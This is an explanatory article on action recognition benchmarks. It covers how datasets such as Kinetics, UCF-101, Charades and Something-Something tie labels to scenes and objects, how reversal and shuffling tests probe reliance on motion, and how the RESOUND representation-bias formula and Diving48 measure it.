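# Rare and compositional benchmarks for action recognition, and whether recognisers rely on scenes and objects

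## How a recogniser can name the right action for the wrong reason

Action recognition is the task of naming what people do in a video, such as playing the violin, opening a drawer or dunking a basketball. It is part of computer vision, the branch of AI that works with images and video, and its uses include surveillance cameras and gesture control. The survey *About Time* (Stergiou and Poppe, 2024) distinguishes it from two related tasks by how much of the action the computer sees. Recognition covers actions visible in full, prediction covers actions still under way, and forecasting covers actions that have not yet begun.

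An action recogniser takes in a clip, usually a few seconds long, scores every label on a list, and picks the label with the highest score. To build one, researchers train a neural network on thousands of clips that people have labelled, adjusting its internal weights until the right labels score highest. They then test it on clips they held back. Top-1 accuracy is the share of those clips for which the model's first choice is correct. UCF-101, a widely used collection of about 13,000 web clips, has 101 labels, so random guessing gets about 1%.

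The held-back clips normally come from the same source as the training clips. A careful split keeps all clips cut from one video on the same side, so that a model cannot score by remembering a particular room. But basketball videos tend to show basketball courts, whoever filmed them, so a random split still leaves courts on both sides.

Two newer kinds of model can recognise actions without any training on the action labels. A contrastive image-text model such as CLIP scores how well a text matches a picture, so a researcher can give it a frame and a list of label names and take the best match. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) did this with the middle frame of each clip and 400 label names, which gives the model no movement to use. A video language model takes the clip and a text question, often with a few possible answers to choose from.

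### Settings, objects and movement

A static cue is information visible in a single frame, such as the setting, an object or clothing, while motion is visible only across frames. The difference is clearest for actions that are the reverse of each other. For example, a single frame of a hand on a half-open drawer fits opening and closing equally well. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* that recognisers mixed up such verbs.

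People can recognise actions from motion alone. The psychologist Gunnar Johansson attached small lights to actors' joints and filmed them so that viewers saw only about a dozen moving dots. Adults reported a vivid impression of a person walking, dancing or cycling, but recognised nothing in single frames, as *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions of a Single Point-of-Light* recounts.

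People do not normally recognise actions from dots, though. In *Actions at a glance*, Reger, Vrabie and colleagues (2025) list posture, movement, scene and objects as separate sources of information, and expect their importance to vary with the action. Objects may be crucial for recognising tool use but less important for waving. According to Kroczek, Roidl and colleagues (2026), in *How are woodworking and baking represented as we walk from the workshop*, earlier experiments found that a mismatched scene interferes with recognising an action, while a fitting one helps when the action is hard to make out. A recogniser that uses the scene is therefore doing something people also do, but this becomes a problem when it has nothing else to rely on.

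Objects raise the same problem, and it is easier to count. Many labels, such as "cut keyboard", combine a verb and an object, and researchers call these compositions. A hundred verbs and a hundred objects make 10,000 possible pairs. Any real collection covers a small fraction of them, and most of its clips show a few common pairs. A composition is seen if the pair occurs in the training data, and unseen if the verb and the object occur there only separately.

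"Zero-shot" has two slightly different meanings. It usually means testing a model on a class with no training examples (few-shot testing allows a handful). In zero-shot compositional testing, the training data includes both the verb and the object, but never together.

### An invented example with a basketball court

As an invented example, suppose a collection has equal numbers of basketball and dancing clips. A court is visible in 95% of the basketball clips and 5% of the dancing clips. One recogniser has learned only to label a clip basketball if it shows a court and dancing otherwise. Another ignores the surroundings, uses only the movement, and is right 90% of the time whatever the setting.

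| Test clips (invented) | Share that keep the usual pairing | Court rule | Motion reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the same source | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Half usual, half reversed | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Pairing reversed: basketball off court, dancing on it | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The court rule's score is the share of clips that keep the usual pairing, so the two recognisers score the same when that share is 90%. Anyone who chooses by the ordinary test will choose the court rule. That choice is reasonable if the software will only sort clips from the same website, where the rule makes half as many mistakes.

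Giving one model both cues can help less than expected. When court and movement disagree, the court favours its label by 19 to 1 (95 against 5), while the movement favours the other by only 9 to 1. If the motion reader's errors are unrelated to the place, the most accurate policy is to follow the court every time. The movement changes no answer until the motion reader is right more than 95% of the time. Real models produce graded scores, so a very clear movement could still outweigh the court, but training that rewards only accuracy can lead a model to ignore the dancer's movement.

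In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with that arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved. It could have classified the training pictures by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules would also work on test pictures of the same kind, so such a test can't show which one the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it passes such a test but fails on systematically different data.

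*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) gives the usual explanation for why models rely on an unintended cue, which is that it is simpler to learn than the intended one. For video, there is direct evidence that objects are the simpler cue. Ahn and colleagues assembled a balanced set in which each of ten verbs occurred with each of ten objects, so the object gave no hint of the verb. A network starting from random weights still learned the objects much faster than the verbs and ended with higher accuracy on them. A bigger dataset does not solve the problem by itself. Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large datasets still contain systematic links of this kind because many of these links, such as cows mostly standing on grass, reflect how the world is.

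### When a correlation counts as spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one between two things with no causal link between them. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) illustrates this with the tides. Tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon drives both, but changing one would not change the other. The correlation is stable, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well.

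The court fits this definition badly. People build courts to play basketball on, so the link is hardly an accident. Machine-learning researchers usually mean something closer to the definition in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which defines a spurious correlation as a co-occurrence that holds while developers build the model but not where people use it. By that definition, whether a correlation is spurious depends on where the model is used. The link between courts and basketball is sound for a sports archive but spurious for a school whose dance class meets in the gym.

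In practice, researchers use the term "spurious correlation" more loosely. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and classified their reasons for objecting to a correlation, allowing more than one reason per paper. The reasons were that it failed to generalise to new data (44% of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%), or was something a human would not use (18%). Only 4% relied on causation. Someone who objects to irrelevant cues will reject the court as a cue for basketball, since the game can also be played in a car park. Someone who objects only to cues humans would not use may have to accept it, because people also use settings to recognise actions.

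Failure to generalise is the most useful of these reasons here because one can test it, but only after specifying the data on which the link should hold. Bell and Wang complain that authors rarely specify this. No rule works on every conceivable set of clips, and it would be odd to want a recogniser to work on a test set with every pairing reversed.

### The data, the model and the damage

The word "bias" has been used for three questions that are often confused: whether the data contain the correlation, whether the model uses it, and whether using it does harm. Representation bias means how well a dataset's labels can be guessed from one kind of cue alone, while background reliance means how far a model's answer depends on the setting rather than the person.

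The data are the easiest to examine. In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (2019), Choi, Gao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the output of an existing network trained to recognise places. From place features alone, it named the right UCF-101 action 59.7% of the time, against 1% by chance. RESOUND, a method for building less biased datasets, expresses this kind of comparison as a formula. *MoHallBench* (2026), a test for video language models, instead measures how verbs and objects occur together in Charades, a collection of everyday household videos. For each pair, it divides how often the verb occurs when the object is present by how often it occurs overall. The logarithm of that ratio is the pointwise mutual information, which is zero when the object makes no difference to how often the verb occurs. In the invented collection, basketball makes up 95% of court clips and 50% of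 all clips, a ratio of 1.9.

Testing whether a model relies on the background requires changing the setting while keeping the movement the same. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) reports such a test, in which computer-generated people performed each action in an autumn park, on a grey urban plaza and in a bright stadium. Across five models, accuracy on jogging and cartwheels hardly depended on the setting, but accuracy on golf and celebrating depended on it a lot. In the autumn park, models tended to give one of a few answers, including golf, whatever the figure was doing. A model's reliance on the background therefore varies by action, and a single average can hide that.

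Whether relying on scenes and objects harms a recogniser depends on the clips it is tested on. Zhou and colleagues cut the people out of their surroundings and gave a standard classifier only the people. On clips that showed a person in front of the wrong background, accuracy rose from 9.62% to 23.34%. On ordinary clips with 50 labels, it fell from 49.93% to 23.46%. Some of that loss may come from removing objects along with the background, but the ordinary clips clearly contained useful evidence outside the person. Geirhos and colleagues, however, recount a real medical case in which relying on such evidence did harm. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to rely on how common pneumonia was there. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

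Developers often train a network on one large video collection and then adapt it to a new task. Choi and colleagues worry that this training may help little if the network has learned scenes instead of actions and the new actions all happen in the same scene.

### Ways of testing for it

Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, tested an ordinary recogniser on clips with the people painted out and on clips with everything except the people blanked. On the original clips, it scored 80.9% across 32 actions for which frame order matters to human viewers. It kept 77% of that accuracy with the people gone and 23% with only the people left. The researchers caution that the people-only result may mislead, because a person on a flat colour looks unlike normal video. Mimed actions need no such editing, because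 the performer leaves out the usual place or object.

Swapping a cue, such as the scene, for one associated with another action reveals more about a recogniser's errors. If a video shows someone eating ice cream on a basketball court, the answer "eating ice cream" suggests that the recogniser relied on the person, while "playing basketball" suggests that it relied on the court. Any other answer is harder to interpret.

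The natural way to test verbs and objects is to hold out combinations, training the model on some verb-object pairs and testing it on others. The test is stricter if it includes hard negatives, which are clips that share the target action's verb or object but do not show the action. For "cut keyboard", these would be clips of somebody typing or cutting bread. Researchers can also collect rare real cases, as with RareAct, a set of unusual actions from the web. This requires no editing, but there may be few clips, and an unusual action can be hard to recognise for reasons unrelated to the pairing.

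*Learning to Deny* (Abdullah, Azad and Rawat, 2026) describes a more recent test, in which clips show the court, the ball and the players but not the action. In the "Not Basketball Dunk" category, for example, people dribble, pass or shoot but nobody dunks. The models had to choose among eleven descriptions. Most video language models scored above 90% when the action was present. When it was absent, most scored between 20% and 35%, and the best scored 51.5%. The models were mainly open ones with up to 72 billion parameters, well short of the strongest systems of late 2026. The low scores also combine two faults. A model may be misled by the court, or it may choose the dunk because the question lists it, since language models tend to go along with whatever a question suggests.

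## How the large video collections were made, and which cues they tie to the labels

Whether a setting such as a basketball court reveals the action label depends on how researchers gathered the clips. For most large collections, they either searched the web for videos matching a list of labels or gave people the labels and asked them to film something. A search tends to return videos of the action in its usual places and with its usual objects. Commissioned filming gives researchers some, though limited, control over both.

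| Collection | First release | Where the clips come from | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 2012 | YouTube, checked by hand | 13,320 clips | 101 actions |
| ActivityNet | 2015 | Web search, checked by crowd workers | about 28,000 long videos | 203 activities |
| Charades | 2016 | Crowd workers acting out scripts at home | 9,848 videos | 157 actions |
| Kinetics-400 | 2017 | YouTube, checked by crowd workers | 306,245 clips | 400 actions |
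| Something-Something | 2017 | Crowd workers filming templates | 108,499 clips (220,847 in version 2) | 174 templates |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 2018 | Head cameras in people's own kitchens | about 90,000 segments since the 2020 extension | 97 verbs, 300 nouns |
| Scenes-Objects-Actions | 2018 | Random sample of Facebook videos | 562,000 videos | 49 scenes, 356 objects, 148 actions |
| HowTo100M | 2019 | Narrated instruction videos on YouTube | 136 million clips | None; the text is the speech |

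### Searching the web for a label

Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012), in *UCF101*, used the simplest version of the method. They downloaded videos from YouTube and removed the irrelevant ones by hand. About half of their classes are sports. Each class has 25 groups of four to seven clips, and the clips in a group may share a background or an actor. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, point out that UCF101 comes from only about 2,500 videos, and that seven of its clips show the same person brushing their hair. Each action therefore appears in roughly 25 places. Soomro and colleagues recommend testing on one group at a time and training on the other 24, so that clips from the same group are never in both the training and test sets.

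*ActivityNet* (Caba Heilbron, Escorcia and colleagues, 2015) was an attempt to move away from sports. The paper notes that Americans spend 1.7 hours a day on household activities and 18 minutes on sport and exercise. The researchers picked 203 activities from the list used in the US Department of Labor's time-use survey. They searched for videos of each by name, and also by synonyms and broader and narrower terms to get more varied results. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, then removed the wrong videos and marked where the activity started and stopped. The marking matters because a search for "preparing pasta" also returns footage of the chef talking, and a recogniser given the whole video can use everything around the activity as a clue.

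The Kinetics procedure has more steps, and several of them favour static cues. Kay and colleagues searched for YouTube videos whose titles matched their list of actions. They then ran image classifiers on single frames of each video and cut a ten-second clip around each of the two highest-scoring frames. The classifiers had been trained on images that people selected in Google Image Search after typing a query such as "climbing tree". Crowd workers watched the clips without sound and were asked whether they could see a person performing the action. Each clip was shown to at most five workers and needed three to say yes. The researchers then kept one clip per video, removed near-duplicates, and merged, split or dropped classes that a trial recogniser often confused.

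Kay and colleagues considered whether the image classifiers might have made the clips less varied. They were not very concerned, because the whole video is about the action and a clip contains hundreds of other frames. This is a fair answer about variety, but it doesn't address static cues. Each clip is centred on a frame in which an image classifier, which can't detect movement, recognised the action, so the clip usually includes static cues to the label, however varied the other frames are.

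The choice of labels also tied actions to objects. Kay and colleagues found that specific names such as "riding mule" brought in far fewer wrong videos than general ones such as "riding", so they took less work to check. But a recogniser can name "riding mule" by detecting the mule. Kinetics has separate classes for playing the violin and playing the trumpet, which differ in the instrument, but also pairs such as dribbling and dunking a basketball, where the object does not help to tell the classes apart.

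For the baseline experiment in the Kinetics paper, one network was trained on colour frames and another on optical flow, which records only how pixels move from frame to frame. The flow network was 5.3 times as accurate as the colour network for "rock scissors paper" and 2.8 times as accurate for "air drumming". The ratio was 0.1 for "cooking sausages" and rounded to zero for "making a sandwich". Over all classes, the flow network scored 49.5% and the colour network 56.0%, so Kinetics contains plenty of usable movement, but a recogniser doesn't need it for many of the labels.

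The Kinetics team also checked whether recognisers did worse on some groups of people. Adults wrestling in a ring seemed easier to classify than children wrestling at home, but the team couldn't tell whether the wrestlers' age or the scene caused the difference.

Two papers disagree about what a web search returns. In *Scenes-Objects-Actions*, Ray, Wang and colleagues argue that search engines put unambiguous matches first, so the collections fill up with typical examples that are easy to classify. For *Hollywood in Homes*, Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues (2016) searched YouTube for ordinary actions such as opening a refrigerator and got entertaining, often atypical videos, since people rarely upload the boring ones. Both papers can be right, because a video can be unrepresentative of daily life and still clearly match its title. For sports, people upload ordinary games, so the results are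 probably both representative and clear matches.

### Giving people the action and letting them film it

Sigurdsson and colleagues wanted videos of mundane activities for Charades, so they paid people to make them. They took a vocabulary of 40 objects and 30 actions from 549 film scripts. Each crowd worker saw one type of room, five random objects and five random actions, then chose two of the objects and two of the actions and wrote a short, realistic scene. Workers then filmed themselves acting out the scripts at home, in videos of about 30 seconds. Other workers checked the videos and listed which actions occurred and when. The collection shows 267 people and has an average of 6.8 actions per video.

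The random prompts weaken the usual links between actions, objects and rooms, but two later steps bring some of them back. Workers chose two objects from five and were told to be realistic, and most people will pair the pillow with "lying down" if they can. The researchers then collected combinations of verb, preposition and noun from the scripts and grouped the most frequent ones into 157 classes, so an odd combination that only one worker thought of would not have become a label. Many of the labels, such as "pouring into cup", still name the object. The room, however, is not a strong clue to the action, except for the kitchen, the home office and the bathroom.

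Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, used label templates that don't name the objects, such as "Dropping [something] into [something]". A worker chose a template, filmed the action with any suitable objects, and typed in what the objects were. The researchers did not assign objects because most combinations of a verb and an object make no sense (their example is moving an elephant on the table).

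As a result, workers spread each verb over many objects. The 1,133 workers of the first version typed 23,137 different object names. This total counts names separately even if they differ only in capitals, articles or word endings, and Goyal and colleagues estimate that there are at least a few thousand distinct objects. In *Something-Else*, Materzynska, Xiao and colleagues (2019) count 12,554 object descriptions in the second version. The first version has about 620 clips per template, so no single object can dominate most verbs.

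A second design choice, grouping templates for similar actions, probably matters as much. One group, for example, covers poking something so lightly that it doesn't move, poking it so that it moves a little, and poking it so that it falls over. Goyal and colleagues encouraged workers to film several actions from a group with the same object. The same cup, and presumably the same table, can then appear under several labels, so neither helps to choose between them. Some groups also include pretended actions, such as "Pretending to put something behind something", because the researchers expected networks to "cheat" by using the type of object, the position of the hand or the shaking of the camera. Their best network at the time got only 11.5% on all 174 classes.

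Even when workers choose their own objects, some actions remain linked to certain kinds of object, because people pour liquids and tear thin things. The researchers put all of each worker's clips in either training or testing, but they did not separate objects in the same way. Materzynska and colleagues observe that a verb-object pair in the test set may therefore also occur in training, so a high score may partly reflect familiar pairings. Their own split of the collection tests verbs with objects they were not paired with in training.

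### Filmed cooking and spoken instructions

For EPIC-Kitchens, participants wore a head-mounted camera in their own kitchens and filmed whatever they cooked over several days, without a script. Afterwards they described what they had done, and the researchers turned each description into a verb and a noun, such as "wash" and "pan".

Since every clip takes place in a kitchen, the type of room can't give away the action. But a recogniser can still use smaller parts of the setting, such as a sink, which makes washing likely, or a chopping board, which makes cutting likely. The camera also points down at the hands, so the object is usually large and near the middle of the picture. Verbs and nouns occur together as often as they do in real cooking, so there are many clips of cutting onions and few of cutting anything unusual. Researchers who want rare combinations have to search the data for them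 or hold some out of training.

HowTo100M has no class labels. Its creators searched YouTube for about 23,000 tasks from the how-to site WikiHow and kept videos with English subtitles, most of them generated by speech recognition. Each training example pairs a line of speech with the seconds of video in which someone speaks it. This requires almost no manual labelling, which is how the collection reached 136 million clips.

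Narrated instructional videos avoid the problem of fixed labels, but their speech is a better guide to objects than to movement. People who explain a task tend to name the things they are using, and they may say "now add the butter" well before or after the butter goes in. A network that learns to match speech with pictures can therefore match many clips by recognising objects such as butter. Movement is harder to learn because the verb and the movement it describes often fall in different clips. The videos were also found by searching for task names, so most show the task in its usual setting.

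### A collection with all three kinds of label

Ray and colleagues tried to avoid using a search engine by sampling public Facebook videos at random and taking one clip of about ten seconds from a random point in each. Annotators typed in the scenes, objects and actions they saw, the researchers merged these words into a fixed list, and annotators then checked every label against the list. The most common labels are mundane, such as "speaking to camera". Only 105,000 of the 562,000 videos (18.7%) have scene, object and action labels.

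These labels can be used to measure how well one kind of cue predicts another. Ray and colleagues trained three copies of a video network, one to recognise scenes, one objects and one actions. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier to predict actions from its output. They scored the classifiers by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a model ranks clips with a label above clips without it. The classifier scored 18.3 with the scene network, 29.9 with the object network and 34.8 with the action network.

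Objects therefore came close to actions even in a random sample, which suggests that search engines are not the only source of the link. But the comparison has a weakness, because the object network trained on 2.93 million labels and the action network on 484,000, so the object network may have learned more about video in general. It also processed 32 frames at a time, so its features may include some movement.

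Ray and colleagues' collection was much harder for models than Kinetics. The best models' first five guesses included about 45% of the correct labels, against more than 93% on Kinetics. Ray and colleagues take this as a sign that search returns easy videos. Some of the gap must come from other differences, since their clips have several labels each, many of them rare.

Their transfer experiment is better evidence that the source of the clips matters. Training on Kinetics before UCF-101 raised accuracy on UCF-101 from 67.6% to 92.6%, while training on the Facebook videos first raised it only to 84.7%. On Charades, which crowd workers filmed, the scores were nearly equal, rising from 9.8 to 16.8 with Kinetics and 15.3 with the Facebook videos. Kinetics and UCF-101 both come from YouTube searches, and a network trained on one seems to learn patterns that help on the other.

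### Playing the clips backwards

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning*, tested whether a recogniser uses the order of events by reversing the clips. They trained I3D, a network whose filters span several frames, on clips in normal order, then tested it on clips played forwards and backwards. For comparison, they did the same with I2D, a version whose filters each cover one frame.

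| Test clips | I3D, top-1 accuracy (%) | I2D, top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics, forwards | 71.1 | 67.0 |
| Kinetics, backwards | 71.1 | 67.2 |
| Something-Something, forwards | 45.8 | 34.4 |
| Something-Something, backwards | 15.2 | 35.2 |

Materzynska and colleagues say such tests give almost the same classification result. The table gives only accuracy, so I3D could have changed its answer on some Kinetics clips and still had the same accuracy, although identical accuracy makes large changes unlikely.

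The reversal test measures only whether the direction of time matters, so it doesn't show that I3D ignored movement on Kinetics. In a reversed video of someone playing the violin, the bow still moves and the action still looks like violin playing. I3D also beat I2D by four points on Kinetics, so looking across frames helped.

I3D's score on Something-Something dropped to 15.2% when clips were played backwards, a sign that it had learned direction. A reversed clip of a cup being pushed from left to right shows a cup moving from right to left, which is another label in the collection. A recogniser that labels the reversed motion correctly therefore gets zero for the clip. This is why I3D fell well below I2D, which could not distinguish the two directions.

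Shuffling the frames is a harsher test because it destroys the movement as well. In *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos*, Zhou, Andonian and colleagues (2017) trained one version of their network on ordered frames and another on shuffled frames. The shuffled version did much worse on Something-Something, above all on one-way movements such as "Moving something down", but they observed no difference on UCF-101.

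They also used six collections to compare two ways of combining eight frames. One averages the frames' features, which discards their order. The other passes ordered sets of frames through a small extra network.

| Collection | Source | Frames averaged | Frames in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | YouTube | 82.7 | 83.8 |
| Kinetics (200 classes) | YouTube | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| Moments | YouTube | 24.1 | 25.9 |
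| Something-Something | Crowd workers | 19.5 | 34.4 |
| Jester (hand gestures) | Crowd workers | 85.4 | 95.3 |
| Charades (mean average precision) | Crowd workers | 11.3 | 25.2 |

The extra network's additional weights probably don't explain the gains, because it gained two points at most on the YouTube collections. Zhou, Andonian and colleagues attribute the difference to how the clips were made. A crowd worker films one action from start to finish, while a clip cut from a YouTube video usually starts and ends partway through an action. The Kinetics team later made a similar point in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* (2019), writing that the collection process suits continual actions but is not well suited to actions that progress over time.

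These experiments all depend on what a particular network can learn, so Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019), in *Only Time Can Tell*, showed shuffled clips to people. Randomly ordered frames flicker unpleasantly and create false movement, so the researchers showed the frames alternately on the left and right of the screen. Viewers chose among 5 to 15 similar labels, and the researchers compared their accuracy with that of viewers who saw the normal clip. Shuffling reduced accuracy most for actions that share a setting and clothing, such as different kinds of skiing or dancing, and for facial actions such as yawning and sneezing.

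Only 32 of the 400 Kinetics classes and 18 of the 174 Something-Something classes were listed as needing frame order. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the researchers required a drop of more than 40 points after shuffling for Kinetics and more than 60 for Something-Something. Something-Something did have the larger share of classes that suffer from shuffling, but people could still identify many of its actions from the shuffled frames. They could probably work out the order in some cases, since a torn sheet of paper must come after a whole one. A good score on Something-Something therefore doesn't prove that a recogniser follows movement from frame to frame.

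Researchers still run these tests in 2026, mostly on networks that turn a clip into a list of numbers for other programs to use. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares these numbers for a clip played forwards and backwards, where a score of 1 means that reversal changes nothing. On Something-Something clips, the score was 0.39 for V-JEPA 1, which learns by predicting hidden parts of a video in an abstract form, and 0.85 for VideoPrism, a contrastive model. On cooking clips, the two models scored 0.37 and 0.85. The way a network learns therefore matters, as well as the clips it learns from.

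*Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) describes tests built from Charades and EPIC-Kitchens that require a model to tell actions from their reverses. Extra training raised one model's scores by 10.7 points on the Charades test and 12.6 on the EPIC-Kitchens test. Both gains disappeared when the frames were shuffled, so the model had evidently learned something about order that it mostly lacked before.

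### Videos that disappear

The Kinetics team publishes web addresses and time stamps, so users have to download the clips from YouTube. About 3% of the videos disappear each year because people delete them or make them private. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (2020) reports that 220,033 of the 246,245 training clips and 18,059 of the 20,000 validation clips in Kinetics-400 were left by October 2020. By 2017, Xie and colleagues had already had to put together a new version of a smaller Kinetics dataset because some of its videos had gone.

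Two papers that both report accuracy on Kinetics-400 may therefore have trained and tested on different clips. The effect on test accuracy depends on which clips are missing. Suppose a model scores 80% on the full validation set. If the 1,941 missing clips were a random selection, its score on the rest would typically change by about a tenth of a point. If the model was ten points less accurate on the missing clips than on the others, its score would rise by about one point, enough to change the order of two similar models. The team that trained later also had fewer clips to train on. Comparisons within one paper avoid most of these problems if the researchers ran every model themselves on the same files.

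When the Kinetics team extended the collection, it replaced lost clips with new ones instead of restoring the original set. *A Short Note about Kinetics-600* (2018) also describes changes to how the team found videos. Crowd workers uploaded their Something-Something clips directly to the researchers' platform, so those clips don't disappear when YouTube accounts are deleted.

### What is still in use

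In *A Large-scale Study of Spatiotemporal Representation Learning with a New Benchmark* (2023), Deng, Yang and Chen listed Kinetics, Something-Something, UCF-101 and the older HMDB-51 as the most widely used test collections. They complained that these consist mostly of daily and sports actions and that many researchers tune their models on the same clips they report results on.

Most of the large collections are still used, increasingly as source material for new tests. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) includes 800 videos from Something-Something, Kinetics and two other sources, each paired with a reversed copy. The researchers chose events with an obvious direction, such as pouring and melting, rather than actions like violin playing, whose direction is hard to see. MoHallBench (2026) draws on Charades, and the tests for reversed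 actions draw on Charades and EPIC-Kitchens.

Some newer networks also train on these collections. V-JEPA 1, a 2024 model included in the 2026 reversal comparison, learned from a mixture of HowTo100M, Kinetics and Something-Something clips without using their labels. But the clips still mostly show people acting in the usual places, and a network can learn to associate an action with its usual place without labels.

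## RESOUND and Diving48: how far scenes, objects and people give away the label

Playing clips backwards tests a model, but a researcher can also test a dataset by measuring how well a classifier does on it without access to movement. Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018) quantified this in *RESOUND* as representation bias. They computed it for seven existing datasets and for Diving48, a dataset of competitive dives that they designed to score low.

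RESOUND begins its case for the measure by using coins to explain what more data can and can't fix. Suppose a researcher owns only biased coins that land heads 30% of the time. After 100 tosses, the estimated chance of heads is typically within about 4.6 points of 30%, and after 10,000 tosses it is typically within half a point. The extra tosses make the researcher very sure of 30%, but they don't correct the estimate for coins in general, most of which land heads half the time.

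Video collections have the same problem. Adding more clips makes it clearer which recogniser is best on similar clips, but it doesn't change which cues lead to the right label. In both ActivityNet and UCF-101, "playing piano" is the only label with pianos in it, so a piano detector can pick out that label however many clips there are.

Li and colleagues call a dataset well calibrated if the evidence the task truly requires gives a higher score than any other evidence. Researchers tend to treat the top-scoring method as the closest to correct, which is only safe on a well-calibrated dataset. Nobody knows exactly what evidence action recognition requires, so nobody can check calibration directly. Li and colleagues instead measured how much better than random guessing a method scores when it uses evidence that should not be enough.

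RESOUND accepts the use of static cues. If detecting people helps to recognise some actions, a recogniser should do it. But the paper warns that someone who gets a high score by combining enough object detectors might conclude that recognising actions is simply recognising objects.

### The formula and the three frozen networks

The representation bias of a collection towards one kind of evidence is

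B = log(M / M_rnd)

where M is the accuracy of the best classifier that uses only that evidence, and M_rnd is the accuracy of random guessing. The bias is zero if the evidence is no better than guessing.

Nobody can try every possible classifier, so Li and colleagues used one each for objects, scenes and people. They started with three copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, 365 kinds of place and 204 attributes of people respectively. They froze the networks so that none could adapt to the new task, and recorded the 2,048 numbers each produced for a frame just before its final layer. A linear classifier, which can only add up weighted inputs, then learned to name the action from those numbers. For each test clip, they averaged the classifier's scores over 25 evenly spaced frames, which discards the order of the frames.

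The UCF-101 figure from Choi and colleagues, 59.7% from scene features against 1% by chance, fits this formula. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 4.09, which matches the published bias. (Li and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm.)

| Collection | Labels | Object bias | Scene bias | People bias | Object bias converted to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 1.47 | 1.39 | 1.47 | 74% |
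| Hollywood2 | 10 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.64 | 54% |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 3.16 | 2.92 | 2.98 | 47% |
| UCF-101 | 101 | 4.33 | 4.09 | 4.23 | 76% |
| ActivityNet (later version) | 200 | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.49 | 20% |
| Kinetics | 400 | 4.51 | 3.96 | 4.31 | 23% |
| Charades | 157 | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2.04 | 5% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 1.44 | 9% |

KTH and Hollywood2 are small early datasets. Li and colleagues concluded from their figures that Diving48 is much less biased than the other modern datasets, and that a larger dataset is not necessarily less biased, since the largest, Kinetics, is also the most biased.

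### What the logarithm hides

Li and colleagues don't report the values in the last column of the table, which are the accuracy of random guessing multiplied by e to the power of the bias. For Kinetics, e^4.51 is about 91, and 91 times 0.25% is about 23%.

Datasets with similar object biases can differ widely once bias is converted to accuracy. Kinetics and UCF-101 have similar object biases, but the accuracy from object features is about a quarter on Kinetics and three quarters on UCF-101. KTH and Diving48 have almost the same object bias, but the accuracy is 74% on KTH and 9% on Diving48.

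This happens because the formula is based on how many times better than chance a classifier does, and the number of labels limits that multiple. A classifier that got every KTH clip right would be only six times better than chance, which gives a bias of 1.8. The maximum is 3.9 for Diving48, 4.6 for UCF-101 and 6.0 for Kinetics. Li and colleagues noticed that bias tends to rise with the number of labels and took this as a warning about future datasets, but some of the rise comes from the formula.

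Whether Kinetics is the most biased dataset therefore depends on the scale. On the logarithmic scale, it has the most object and person bias, while UCF-101 has the most scene bias. By accuracy, Kinetics ranks fifth of eight for objects. Accuracy isn't neutral either, because choosing among 400 labels is harder than among six.

Comparing collections is fairer when each has the same number of labels. In another experiment, Li and colleagues drew three labels at random from each existing collection, ten times over, and measured the bias again. The maximum for three labels is 1.10. UCF-101 had an average object bias of 1.08, Kinetics 1.00, KTH 0.99, ActivityNet 0.89 and Charades 0.62. Kinetics is still near the top, but below the far smaller UCF-101. This supports the claim that a large collection can still be biased, but not the claim that the largest collection is the most biased. Three random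 labels are an easy test, however, since they will often be as different as skiing and cooking.

That experiment was meant to find the three labels with the least bias. For ActivityNet these were hanging wallpaper, installing carpet and painting, which all happen in a house under renovation. Their object bias was 0.41, or about 50% accuracy where guessing would give 33%. Bias therefore depends on which labels a dataset includes together. Searching for larger sets this way is impractical, because Kinetics alone has more than ten million combinations of three labels.

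Three other limits matter when reading the table:

- Each figure comes from one network and one simple classifier, so it is a lower bound. Better features could get more out of the same frames.
- The "object" features contain more than objects. KTH consists of movements such as walking and hand clapping, with no objects to recognise, and the object network still gets 74%, presumably from posture. This may also be why the three biases are so close together in every collection.
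- The formula compares static evidence with guessing, whereas calibration compares it with the best evidence. Static features get only 5% on Charades, but people there often do several things at once, so any classifier that must pick one label will do badly.

### Forty-eight dives into similar pools

Diving48 has 48 labels that share the same surroundings, whereas in most datasets each label has its own. Each label combines the take-off, the number of somersaults, the number of twists and the position of the body in flight, and some pairs of labels differ only in the number of somersaults. The international swimming federation defines the dives, so there is little ambiguity about which label a dive should get.

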